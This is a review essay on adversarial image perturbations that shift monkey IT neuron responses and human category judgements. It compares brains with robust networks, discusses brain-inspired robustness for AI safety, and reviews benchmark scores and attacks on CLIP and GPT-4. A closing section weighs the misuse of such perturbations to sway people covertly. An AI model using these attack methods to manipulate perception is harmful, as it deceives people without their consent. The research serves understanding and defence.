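As with the imaginary linear site, the effect of a small perturbation on a brain depends on the perturbation's length, the length of the brain's true gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and that gradient. The gradient's length measures how sensitive the brain is, and the cosine measures how well the guide model found the most sensitive direction. An experiment reveals only the product of these two. If a perturbation of length 1 produces a change of 0.5 standard deviations, the gradient could have length 0.5 and match the perturbation's direction perfectly, or it could have length 5 with a cosine of 0.1. With the longer gradient, the brain would be ten times as sensitive, mostly in directions that the network does not share.

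Transfer therefore proves some overlap, but the overlap can be small. Reznik and colleagues similarly argue that perturbations can transfer because two systems partly correspond, even if their category boundaries differ.

Standard guide models seem to overlap only slightly with human vision, since the perturbations in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments shifted people's choices far less than a network's. The overlap is much greater for robust guide models. Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Golan and others, which used small, simple images that standard and robust networks classified differently. People's classifications tended to match the robust network's.

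Comparisons across whole sets of pictures are less favourable to robust networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested whether the evidence for one category over another varies across images in nine of these networks as it does in macaque V4 and IT cortex. The robust networks were highly consistent with one another but matched the monkeys poorly. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the 17 robust models not used to make the pictures agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. This lower consistency is probably because the pictures were designed to make robust classifiers disagree.

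These findings do not contradict the successful experiments on neurons. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images. A robust network's gradients could therefore be useful for altering brain responses to ordinary photographs even if the network classifies unusual pictures differently from people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes the remaining mismatch as one of dimensions, with network categories extending in many more dimensions than human ones. Even in highly robust networks, the categories come close to people's only for those with the fewest dimensions. On this account, many of the changes that move a picture into a network's category would be meaningless to a person.

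### Unequal access to networks and brains

Experimenters can attack a network using its exact gradient, but they have to attack a brain through an imperfect model of it. The response changes they measure in brains are therefore lower bounds on the largest possible changes, and the perturbation budgets needed to affect people are upper bounds on the smallest that would work.

A failed attack on a brain is weak evidence that the brain is robust, because a different model might design a perturbation that works. If Gaziv and colleagues had tested only their standard ResNet50 in 2023, they might have concluded that human categories are stable against perturbations up to a length of 30. Perturbations from a robust version of the same network disproved this. The researchers also warn of the opposite error, since a guide model may predict that a perturbation will make people see another category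 when it won't.

Reznik and colleagues' results show how much better a system can look when nobody attacks it directly. Their four classifiers agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures designed to make other models disagree, but only about half the time on pictures designed using the classifier itself. The design forced the average to be about half, but one model in a pair could have agreed with people more often than the other. In simulations where one classifier's predictions determined the human answers, that classifier scored at least 85% on the pictures targeting it. So far, experimenters have tested people only with pictures designed on other systems.

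A failure to change a brain's responses would be more informative if the same guide model had already changed them when larger perturbations were allowed, or if several different guide models had also failed. It would also help to know that more recordings no longer improved the model.

Weaknesses specific to one individual are even harder to find. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each biological visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can target one person's brain directly. A perturbation designed on a general model and tested on a group of people mostly reveals weaknesses that many people share with the model.

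Unequal access also affects the claim that brains are as sensitive as networks. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units of a standard network, and people needed perturbations 11 to 19 times as large to change half of the faces. In the simple linear picture, the tenfold gap for IT sites would disappear if the perturbations had a cosine of only 0.1 with the sites' true gradients, but nobody has measured that cosine. I think some of the gap is probably real and not an artefact of poor guide models, but how much is unknown.

 

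Brains do not look especially stable compared with robust networks. IT sites were slightly more sensitive than robust units, while people needed about twice the perturbation budget that a second robust network did.

### Unstable neurons and stable percepts

Small perturbations can change which category an IT site prefers, yet people hardly notice the smallest of them and keep reporting the same categories. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and suggest two explanations. Recognition may be less robust than people believe, or an unknown mechanism in the IT population or a later area may correct the errors. In 2025, Gaziv and colleagues raised another possibility, that many IT states produce the same percept.

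Part of the paradox may come from comparing perturbations with different goals. Guo and colleagues aimed each perturbation at one site, while a category judgement presumably depends on many. In a simple model, a later area adds up the responses of 1,000 equally sensitive sites with equal weights, and the sites have uncorrelated responses and perpendicular gradients. A perturbation that shifts one site by 3 standard deviations then shifts the sum by only $3/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.09$ standard deviations. But a perturbation of the same length aimed at the sum can shift it by the full 3, by shifting every site about 0.09 standard deviations in the same direction.

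Summing many sites therefore protects against a perturbation aimed at one of them, but it protects against one aimed at the total only if the sites' responses to photographs are more alike than their gradients, as with neurons summed at one electrode. If the responses had a correlation of 0.1 and the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.01, the sum of 1,000 sites would be about a third as sensitive as one site.

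If perception is less stable than people believe, perturbations aimed at categories should change what people report at the same lengths that already shift single sites. Better guide models have brought results closer to this, but nobody has achieved it at such small lengths. This explanation does not fit Guo and colleagues' result at length 1, because people who cannot tell two pictures apart cannot reliably put them in different categories. It could still hold for other perturbations and greater lengths.

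A perturbation could change the IT response without changing the percept if later processing corrects the error. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a proposal by Kim and others that the human visual pathway filters out the signal in adversarial perturbations. To resolve the paradox, this filtering would have to happen after the IT responses that Guo and colleagues counted. If correction takes time, cutting processing short should make people easier to fool. Gaziv and colleagues found at most a modest increase in susceptibility when they showed pictures for 17 milliseconds, but they did not show a mask afterward, so processing could continue after the pictures disappeared.

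If many IT states produce one percept, there may be nothing to correct. A simple weighted readout that chooses among nine categories depends on at most eight independent comparisons. If IT activity varies along 1,000 dimensions, at least 992 of them have no effect on the choice. On average, only 0.8% of the squared length of a random shift would lie in the dimensions that matter. However, failing to notice any difference is a stricter condition than choosing the same category, because colour, texture and every other visible property must also look the same. Some changes in IT activity clearly do matter. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of IT cortex influenced how faces were categorized.

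To decide between these explanations, researchers could record from IT cortex while a monkey names categories and, on other trials, reports whether two pictures differ. They would use three kinds of perturbation at lengths from 1 to 10:

- One would aim at a single site.
- One would aim to change the category that a classifier reads from the recorded population.
- One would change the population as much as possible while keeping that classifier's answer the same.

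If perception is unstable, perturbations aimed at the category should change the monkey's answers even when they are small. If later areas correct errors, the classifier's answer should change but the monkey's should not. If many IT states produce one percept, the monkey should fail to notice some large changes in population activity, even when they are made larger. The classifier would need recordings from enough sites, since a poor readout could also make its answers differ from the monkey's.

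Researchers have done parts of this experiment. Yuan and colleagues collected neural responses and category reports for the same pictures, but the reports came from people and the perturbations were large. Guo and colleagues showed people small perturbations designed for a monkey's IT sites, but asked them only whether two pictures were identical. In 2025, Gaziv and colleagues still listed tests of perception and behaviour as future work.

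### Why perturbations transfer

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the agreement between people and networks to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both have learned. Their main argument is that convolutional and self-attention networks both predicted people's choices, despite their different designs. They also note that perturbations can transfer from a neural network to a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests and does not resemble visual cortex.

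Shared image statistics cannot be the whole explanation, because standard and robust networks learn from the same photographs but only the robust ones produce perturbations that strongly affect people. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that even standard networks fitted to the same brain scans had almost unrelated sensitive directions. Each system seems to rely on its own selection of useful patterns, and the patterns that networks still use after adversarial training may overlap more with those people use.

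Similar architecture explains less of the shared vulnerability. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues tested people on images perturbed using four guide models. All four were ResNet50s, but the effects of their perturbations ranged from almost nothing to a 60% target rate. Self-attention networks, which resemble the visual system less than convolutional networks do, produced perturbations that people found more convincing. Architecture could still matter in ways these tests would miss, because all of the networks build up their answers over many layers and learn from similar photographs.

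The remaining explanation is that a perturbation adds real features of the target, such as part of a face or the outline of a wing. This fits the larger perturbations from robust models, which worked even on pure noise, where there was no object to alter. It fits the smallest perturbations less well, since Veerabadran and colleagues argue that their changes were too small to turn a picture into a real example of the target. The strength of the added edges also only weakly predicted people's choices.

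These accounts partly overlap, because an object feature is a statistical pattern that people can see and name. To find out which perturbations work through visible features, researchers could amplify each perturbation, show it alone on a grey background and ask people what it depicts. If people could name the target only for perturbations from robust models, that would support the view that those perturbations work so well because they contain object features. If people could not name the target even for those perturbations, the effect would have to depend on how the perturbation combines with the photograph.

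### Who decides what counts as an error

Most of the measurements in this research do not require a correct answer, though much of the research describes changed answers as errors. An IT site has no correct firing rate, and neither of two perturbed omelette images is truly more cat-like. These experiments measure sensitivity to perturbations, which researchers can compare between brains and networks without deciding which is right.

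Category reports are different because whether an answer is an error depends on the scoring rule. Gaziv and colleagues treated the clean image's label as correct, but Tramèr and colleagues define the correct label as the one people give the perturbed image, which makes many of the same answers right. Under the second rule, a network can be wrong but people as a group cannot, so people would be immune to adversarial examples by definition.

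Another possible standard is the answer people give after looking carefully. An initial answer would count as an error if people corrected it when given more time. Some answers to Elsayed and colleagues' brief displays would then be errors, but few in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment would be, since longer viewing made little difference there. The standard works poorly for perturbations that keep their effect without a time limit, because it cannot distinguish a lasting illusion from a real change in the picture.

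Some pictures have a correct label that does not depend on how they look. A patient whose mole is photographed either has melanoma or does not. If a perturbation made every dermatologist misdiagnose the patient, they would all be wrong, even if their reading of the altered picture was reasonable. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the correct label depends on whether we are asking what was in front of the camera or what the picture now shows.

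## Whether AI should aim for brain-like robustness

Many researchers have hoped to make machine vision robust by making it more like the brain. The argument rests on three premises:

- Primate vision resists adversarial perturbations.
- It does so because of how its neurons represent images.
- An artificial network with the same representations would resist them too.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience could make AI safer, argues that AI should aim for brain-like robustness. It says that AI systems "need robust sensory systems to be safe", and that today's are brittle while the brain's are robust. If researchers could work out how brains form robust representations, engineers could build them into machines. Since adversarial examples are by definition changes that people do not notice, the roadmap treats human vision as a natural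 place to look for a solution. It adds that visual systems able to cope with the real world evolved through trial and error on a scale no laboratory can match.

The roadmap's main tool is the sensory digital twin, a large encoding model that predicts how neurons in a sensory area respond to arbitrary stimuli. Engineers could use a robust twin as the basis of a classifier, or study it to learn what makes it robust. A more direct method is to train an image classifier partly on recorded cortical responses. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from ten studies of mice and macaques to estimate that a twin could explain 80% of the explainable variance in a neuron's responses after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, or 26 hours in V4.

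### What the IT recordings challenge

IT neurons are sensitive to adversarial examples, so the roadmap's claim that primates and humans "are not sensitive to adversarial examples" is true of their behaviour at most. Guo and colleagues had already found that IT sites were at least as sensitive as units in robust networks. If robustness depended on the stability of single responses, copying those responses would produce a network no more robust than existing ones.

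The recordings therefore challenge the premise that representations make primate vision robust, at least when those representations are measured one site at a time. They provide little evidence about whether primate vision itself is robust, because the monkey only had to look at the pictures. If the protection lies in the whole population of neurons or beyond IT cortex, an engineer who copied IT responses site by site would reproduce the sensitivity without the protection. Guo and colleagues still suggest that finding out how perception stays stable could lead to new methods for machines.

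The premise about behaviour needs qualifying too, because Gaziv and colleagues changed most of people's category reports once they used a robust guide model.

### Can a network inherit robustness?

Mineault and colleagues tested the remaining premise in simulations, with an artificial network in place of the brain. They adversarially trained a small "teacher" network on MNIST-1D, a computer-generated dataset with as many examples as needed. They then trained a "student" network on the teacher's labels. In some runs, the student was also trained to match the teacher's activity on clean examples, so that any two inputs that produced similar activity in the teacher would also do so in the student.

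With the smallest training set, a student that learned only the labels was right 45% of the time under attack. Matching the teacher's activity raised this to 62%. Adversarial training without any matching reached 68%, and combining the two added at most one percentage point. The roadmap notes that even one point can be worth having because gaining it by adversarial training alone could take twice the computing power.

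A student can therefore inherit robustness from a teacher without training on any perturbed examples. But the teacher in this simulation was known to be robust, and the researchers could read its activity without error. When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's activity. Recordings from a real brain are always noisy. The roadmap suggests replacing them with the predictions of a digital twin, which would average out much of the noise.

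A robust artificial network has practical advantages over a brain as a teacher for other networks, because it has no recording noise and can respond to millions of pictures. A brain would be the better teacher only if its representations were more robust or contained something else the network lacks. The recordings from single IT sites give no sign of greater robustness.

A digital twin might also fail to inherit whatever robustness the brain has. Wang and colleagues found that models with nearly equal accuracy on photographs could differ greatly in how well they steered neurons, so a twin that explains 80% of the variance may not share the brain's sensitive directions. Mineault and colleagues recommend training the twin on neurons' responses to adversarial images, measured in a closed loop. Guo and colleagues did this on a small scale for 21 sites.

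### Similarity without causation

Networks that resemble the brain more closely are sometimes more robust, but the resemblance may not be the cause. Gaziv and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adversarial training made networks' internal activity more similar to activity in the ventral stream. In those studies, engineers trained the networks to be robust, and the similarity followed. Robustness and similarity could also both result from something else, such as relying less on fine detail.

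Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that no current theory explains why training on brain responses makes classifiers more robust. They also point out that most studies reporting a benefit compared their networks with standard ones, which are easy to beat. They ask for comparisons with the best adversarially trained networks instead.

Two further controls would help show whether the content of brain data makes a classifier more robust. Researchers could train one classifier to match brain responses assigned to the wrong pictures, and another to match the activity of a standard network. If either became as robust as a classifier trained on correctly matched brain responses, the benefit would come from having an extra training goal rather than from the content of the brain data.

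### Reasons to keep the brain as a model

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that safety depends on what a system does, not on how stable its units are. People withstand much larger changes than standard networks do, as Yuan and colleagues found with faces. Robust networks come much closer to people, but their protection may be narrow. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below random guessing. Nobody has tested people this way, so it is not certain that they would do better. However, nobody trained them to resist one particular kind of perturbation.

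The brain may also become robust with less computation than adversarial training, which requires a search for damaging perturbations at every step. Nothing suggests that children learn to see by such a search, and Gaziv and colleagues explicitly do not claim that human robustness arises from adversarial training. They mention topographic networks, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, as a more biologically plausible possibility. If the brain reaches similar robustness with far less training, engineers could gain from copying how it learns, even if its finished representations are no better than those of a robust network.

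Brain-like robustness would also make AI easier to oversee. A network that fails on invisible noise can fail on any picture, and looking at the picture gives no warning. If it failed only where people fail, an attacker would have to change what the picture appears to show to people, and an overseer could predict many of the failures by looking. According to the roadmap, a system that perceives the world differently from people may also misinterpret their instructions in unfamiliar situations, and a good model of human perception would help it predict what they see.

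However, mistakes that are easy to predict because people make them too may be hard for people to catch. Suppose a classifier and a human reviewer each misread 5% of pictures. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 0.25% of pictures, and the reviewer can catch 95% of the classifier's mistakes. If they misread the same pictures, the reviewer catches none. Human-like perception is therefore most useful when people have to predict what a system will do, and least useful when they have to check its answers.

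### Robust classifiers from 2024 to 2026

The usual measure of progress is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Researchers adopted it partly because their own tests had been too weak. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that the original scores were often more than 10 percentage points too high. An AutoAttack score is still an upper limit on the model's true accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four fail.

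RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by this measure. On CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the best score from 71.1% to 73.7%. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard, the best entry scored 75.3%.

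| Networks | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 2024 | 8 levels | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 entry, survey of July 2026 | 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Average of 98 CIFAR-10 entries from 2018 to 2024 | 8 levels | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| Average of 30 ImageNet entries, survey of July 2026 | 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7% |

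The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's survey date from 2024, so the leading score had not changed for about two years. The field may have reached a practical limit, or researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark. On ImageNet, individual networks do much better than the average. For example, a transformer in Reznik and colleagues' 2026 list has 62% accuracy.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the best standard network. Adversarial training causes only part of this difference, because the best standard networks also have better designs. On average, robust CIFAR-10 networks were 12 percentage points less accurate than the best standard network, but only 7.6 points less accurate than standard networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness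 should always report this loss of accuracy, since a company has to weigh it against protection from attacks that may be rare.

### Is there a human limit?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computing power could raise these scores. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data and fitted a formula for the error $L$. For data of perfect quality, it is

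$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other quantities are constants. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The fit predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. It also predicts that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

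Three members of the research team then classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that the team's best network got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time. If people would also classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The three raters, all from the research team, are a small and unusual sample, and the attacks targeted a network rather than the raters. As the researchers note, the figure therefore does not show how well people would do on images perturbed specifically to fool them. Some of the images were also hard to classify even without perturbation. The raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean versions, which implies that they misclassified about 11% to 15% of the clean ones. Those images alone would account for 3 or 4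 of the 9.5 points by which people fell short.

Even so, some of the perturbations changed what the pictures showed. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly depicted the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues had described this problem, and it is plausible given the size of the perturbations. A change of 8 levels in every pixel value would have a length of about 12 in a 224 by 224 image, and perturbations designed with robust guide models begin to change people's category reports at a length of around 9.

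Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This raises their network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, so the gap stays at 17 points. Invalid images therefore explain why nobody can reach 100%, but not why networks score lower than people. But the comparison favours people, because the difficult images were all ones the network had already got wrong.

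### Models that combine images and text

CIFAR-10 classifiers are small compared with the models people use every day, many of which accept both pictures and text. Bartoldson and colleagues also gave their 2,629 perturbed images to GPT-4, which was right 44% of the time, compared with 64% for the human raters. The perturbations were not designed for GPT-4, so a direct attack might have lowered its accuracy further. But Bartoldson and colleagues do not report how GPT-4 did on the clean versions, so it is unclear how many of its errors the perturbations caused.

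*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a picture matches a description. The researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until CLIP scored the image at least 0.6 against a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 with simple descriptions. The images still looked like noise to people, and the method worked equally well with a string of random letters.

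To estimate how many such images exist, they measured how many directions the images vary in. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and the total number of directions if the variation is spread evenly among them. It was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 for CLIP, compared with about 20 for photographs of one kind of scene. CLIP therefore accepts a vast range of images that no person would.

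The same measure, the number of dimensions per category, fell as robustness rose across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Even the most robust classifier had about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the human figure of about 10 leaves out the drawings, cartoons and badly distorted photographs that people also recognise. The comparison also concerns images built from noise, so it does not show how small a change to a photograph would mislead CLIP.

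*Auto-ART* cites a study that found systematic weaknesses in how models that act on what they see locate things in images and use tools when someone perturbs the input. The figures for GPT-4 and CLIP show that training on huge collections of pictures and text did not by itself produce human-like robustness. Both models are several generations old by 2026, so these figures do not measure how vulnerable the newest models are.

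### Tasks that need more than human robustness

Better-than-human robustness makes little sense where people's answers define the correct label, as in naming everyday objects. But it matters for tasks such as finding a tumour in a scan or spotting a forged banknote, where a system that fails wherever people fail would not help with the cases experts miss.

Benchmarks for such tasks should keep the pictures that mislead people, although Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping them from CIFAR-10, because a doctor may need the most help with those pictures. If a perturbation has erased the evidence, no classifier can recover it, but a good system could report that someone has altered the picture or that its answer is uncertain. Mineault and colleagues count recognising uncertainty as part of robustness.

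Detecting images that someone has altered to influence people is another such task. A detector with the same sensitivity as human vision would miss any change that people miss. A better detector would register faint changes without classifying them as objects. The best design may therefore combine a classifier that ignores small perturbations with a separate detector that finds them.

### Could perturbations sway people?

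The guide models that reveal weaknesses in human vision could also help someone exploit those weaknesses. Gaziv and colleagues warn that their findings may help malicious actors to "subtly and non-consensually disrupt the perception of humans", and they call for defences. The tools are readily available. The team used publicly released code to train their robust networks, and training took about eight days on four graphics processors. Designing perturbations for 100 pictures then took less than five minutes on one processor.

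So far, the image changes have either had small effects or been fairly easy to see. Changes of at most 2 grey levels shifted people's choices by two points, while getting 60% of answers to match a chosen category took a typical change of 20 grey levels. Someone willing to make changes that large could often edit the picture openly instead.

A shift of two points could matter if it reached enough people, but it would not carry over directly to everyday decisions. In the earlier simple model of a noisy impression, the perturbation moved the impression by 0.07 standard deviations. If that impression alone decided a choice, someone equally likely to choose either option would become 2.8 points more likely to choose the favoured one. For someone two standard deviations away from switching, the increase would be only 0.4 points, though that would still change about 4,000 decisions among a million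 such viewers.

This calculation assumes that a perturbation can influence a purchase or a vote the way it influences a judgement about which picture looks more like a cat. None of the experiments tested that. They also did not measure whether the effect lasts after the picture disappears, or whether it still occurs among the text, sound and other pictures on a real web page. Websites often compress and resize images, which removes some fine detail and might weaken perturbations from standard networks more than the smoother ones from robust networks.

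The possible effect on emotion is even less certain. Guo and colleagues hope that such methods could one day adjust internal brain states without disturbing everyday vision. A method that changed people's moods without their noticing would also be well suited to manipulating them, but nobody has yet shown that a small perturbation can do this.

### Seeing like a person and wanting what people want

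These experiments test recognition of what is in a picture and don't measure whether an AI system has good goals. Mineault and colleagues list robustness, which concerns unexpected inputs, separately from specification, which concerns what a system should try to do. Their proposal to model sensory systems falls under robustness. They also suggest copying only selected properties of human brains, because brains produce prejudice and war as well as reliable vision.

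After more than a decade, researchers still cannot make a network classify tiny pictures as people do across all possible inputs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues by analogy that making AI systems act on human values across all possible images and texts may be harder still. That warning is reasonable, but a better image classifier would not solve the harder problem. For example, a car could recognise a pedestrian exactly as a person does and still be programmed to brake too late.
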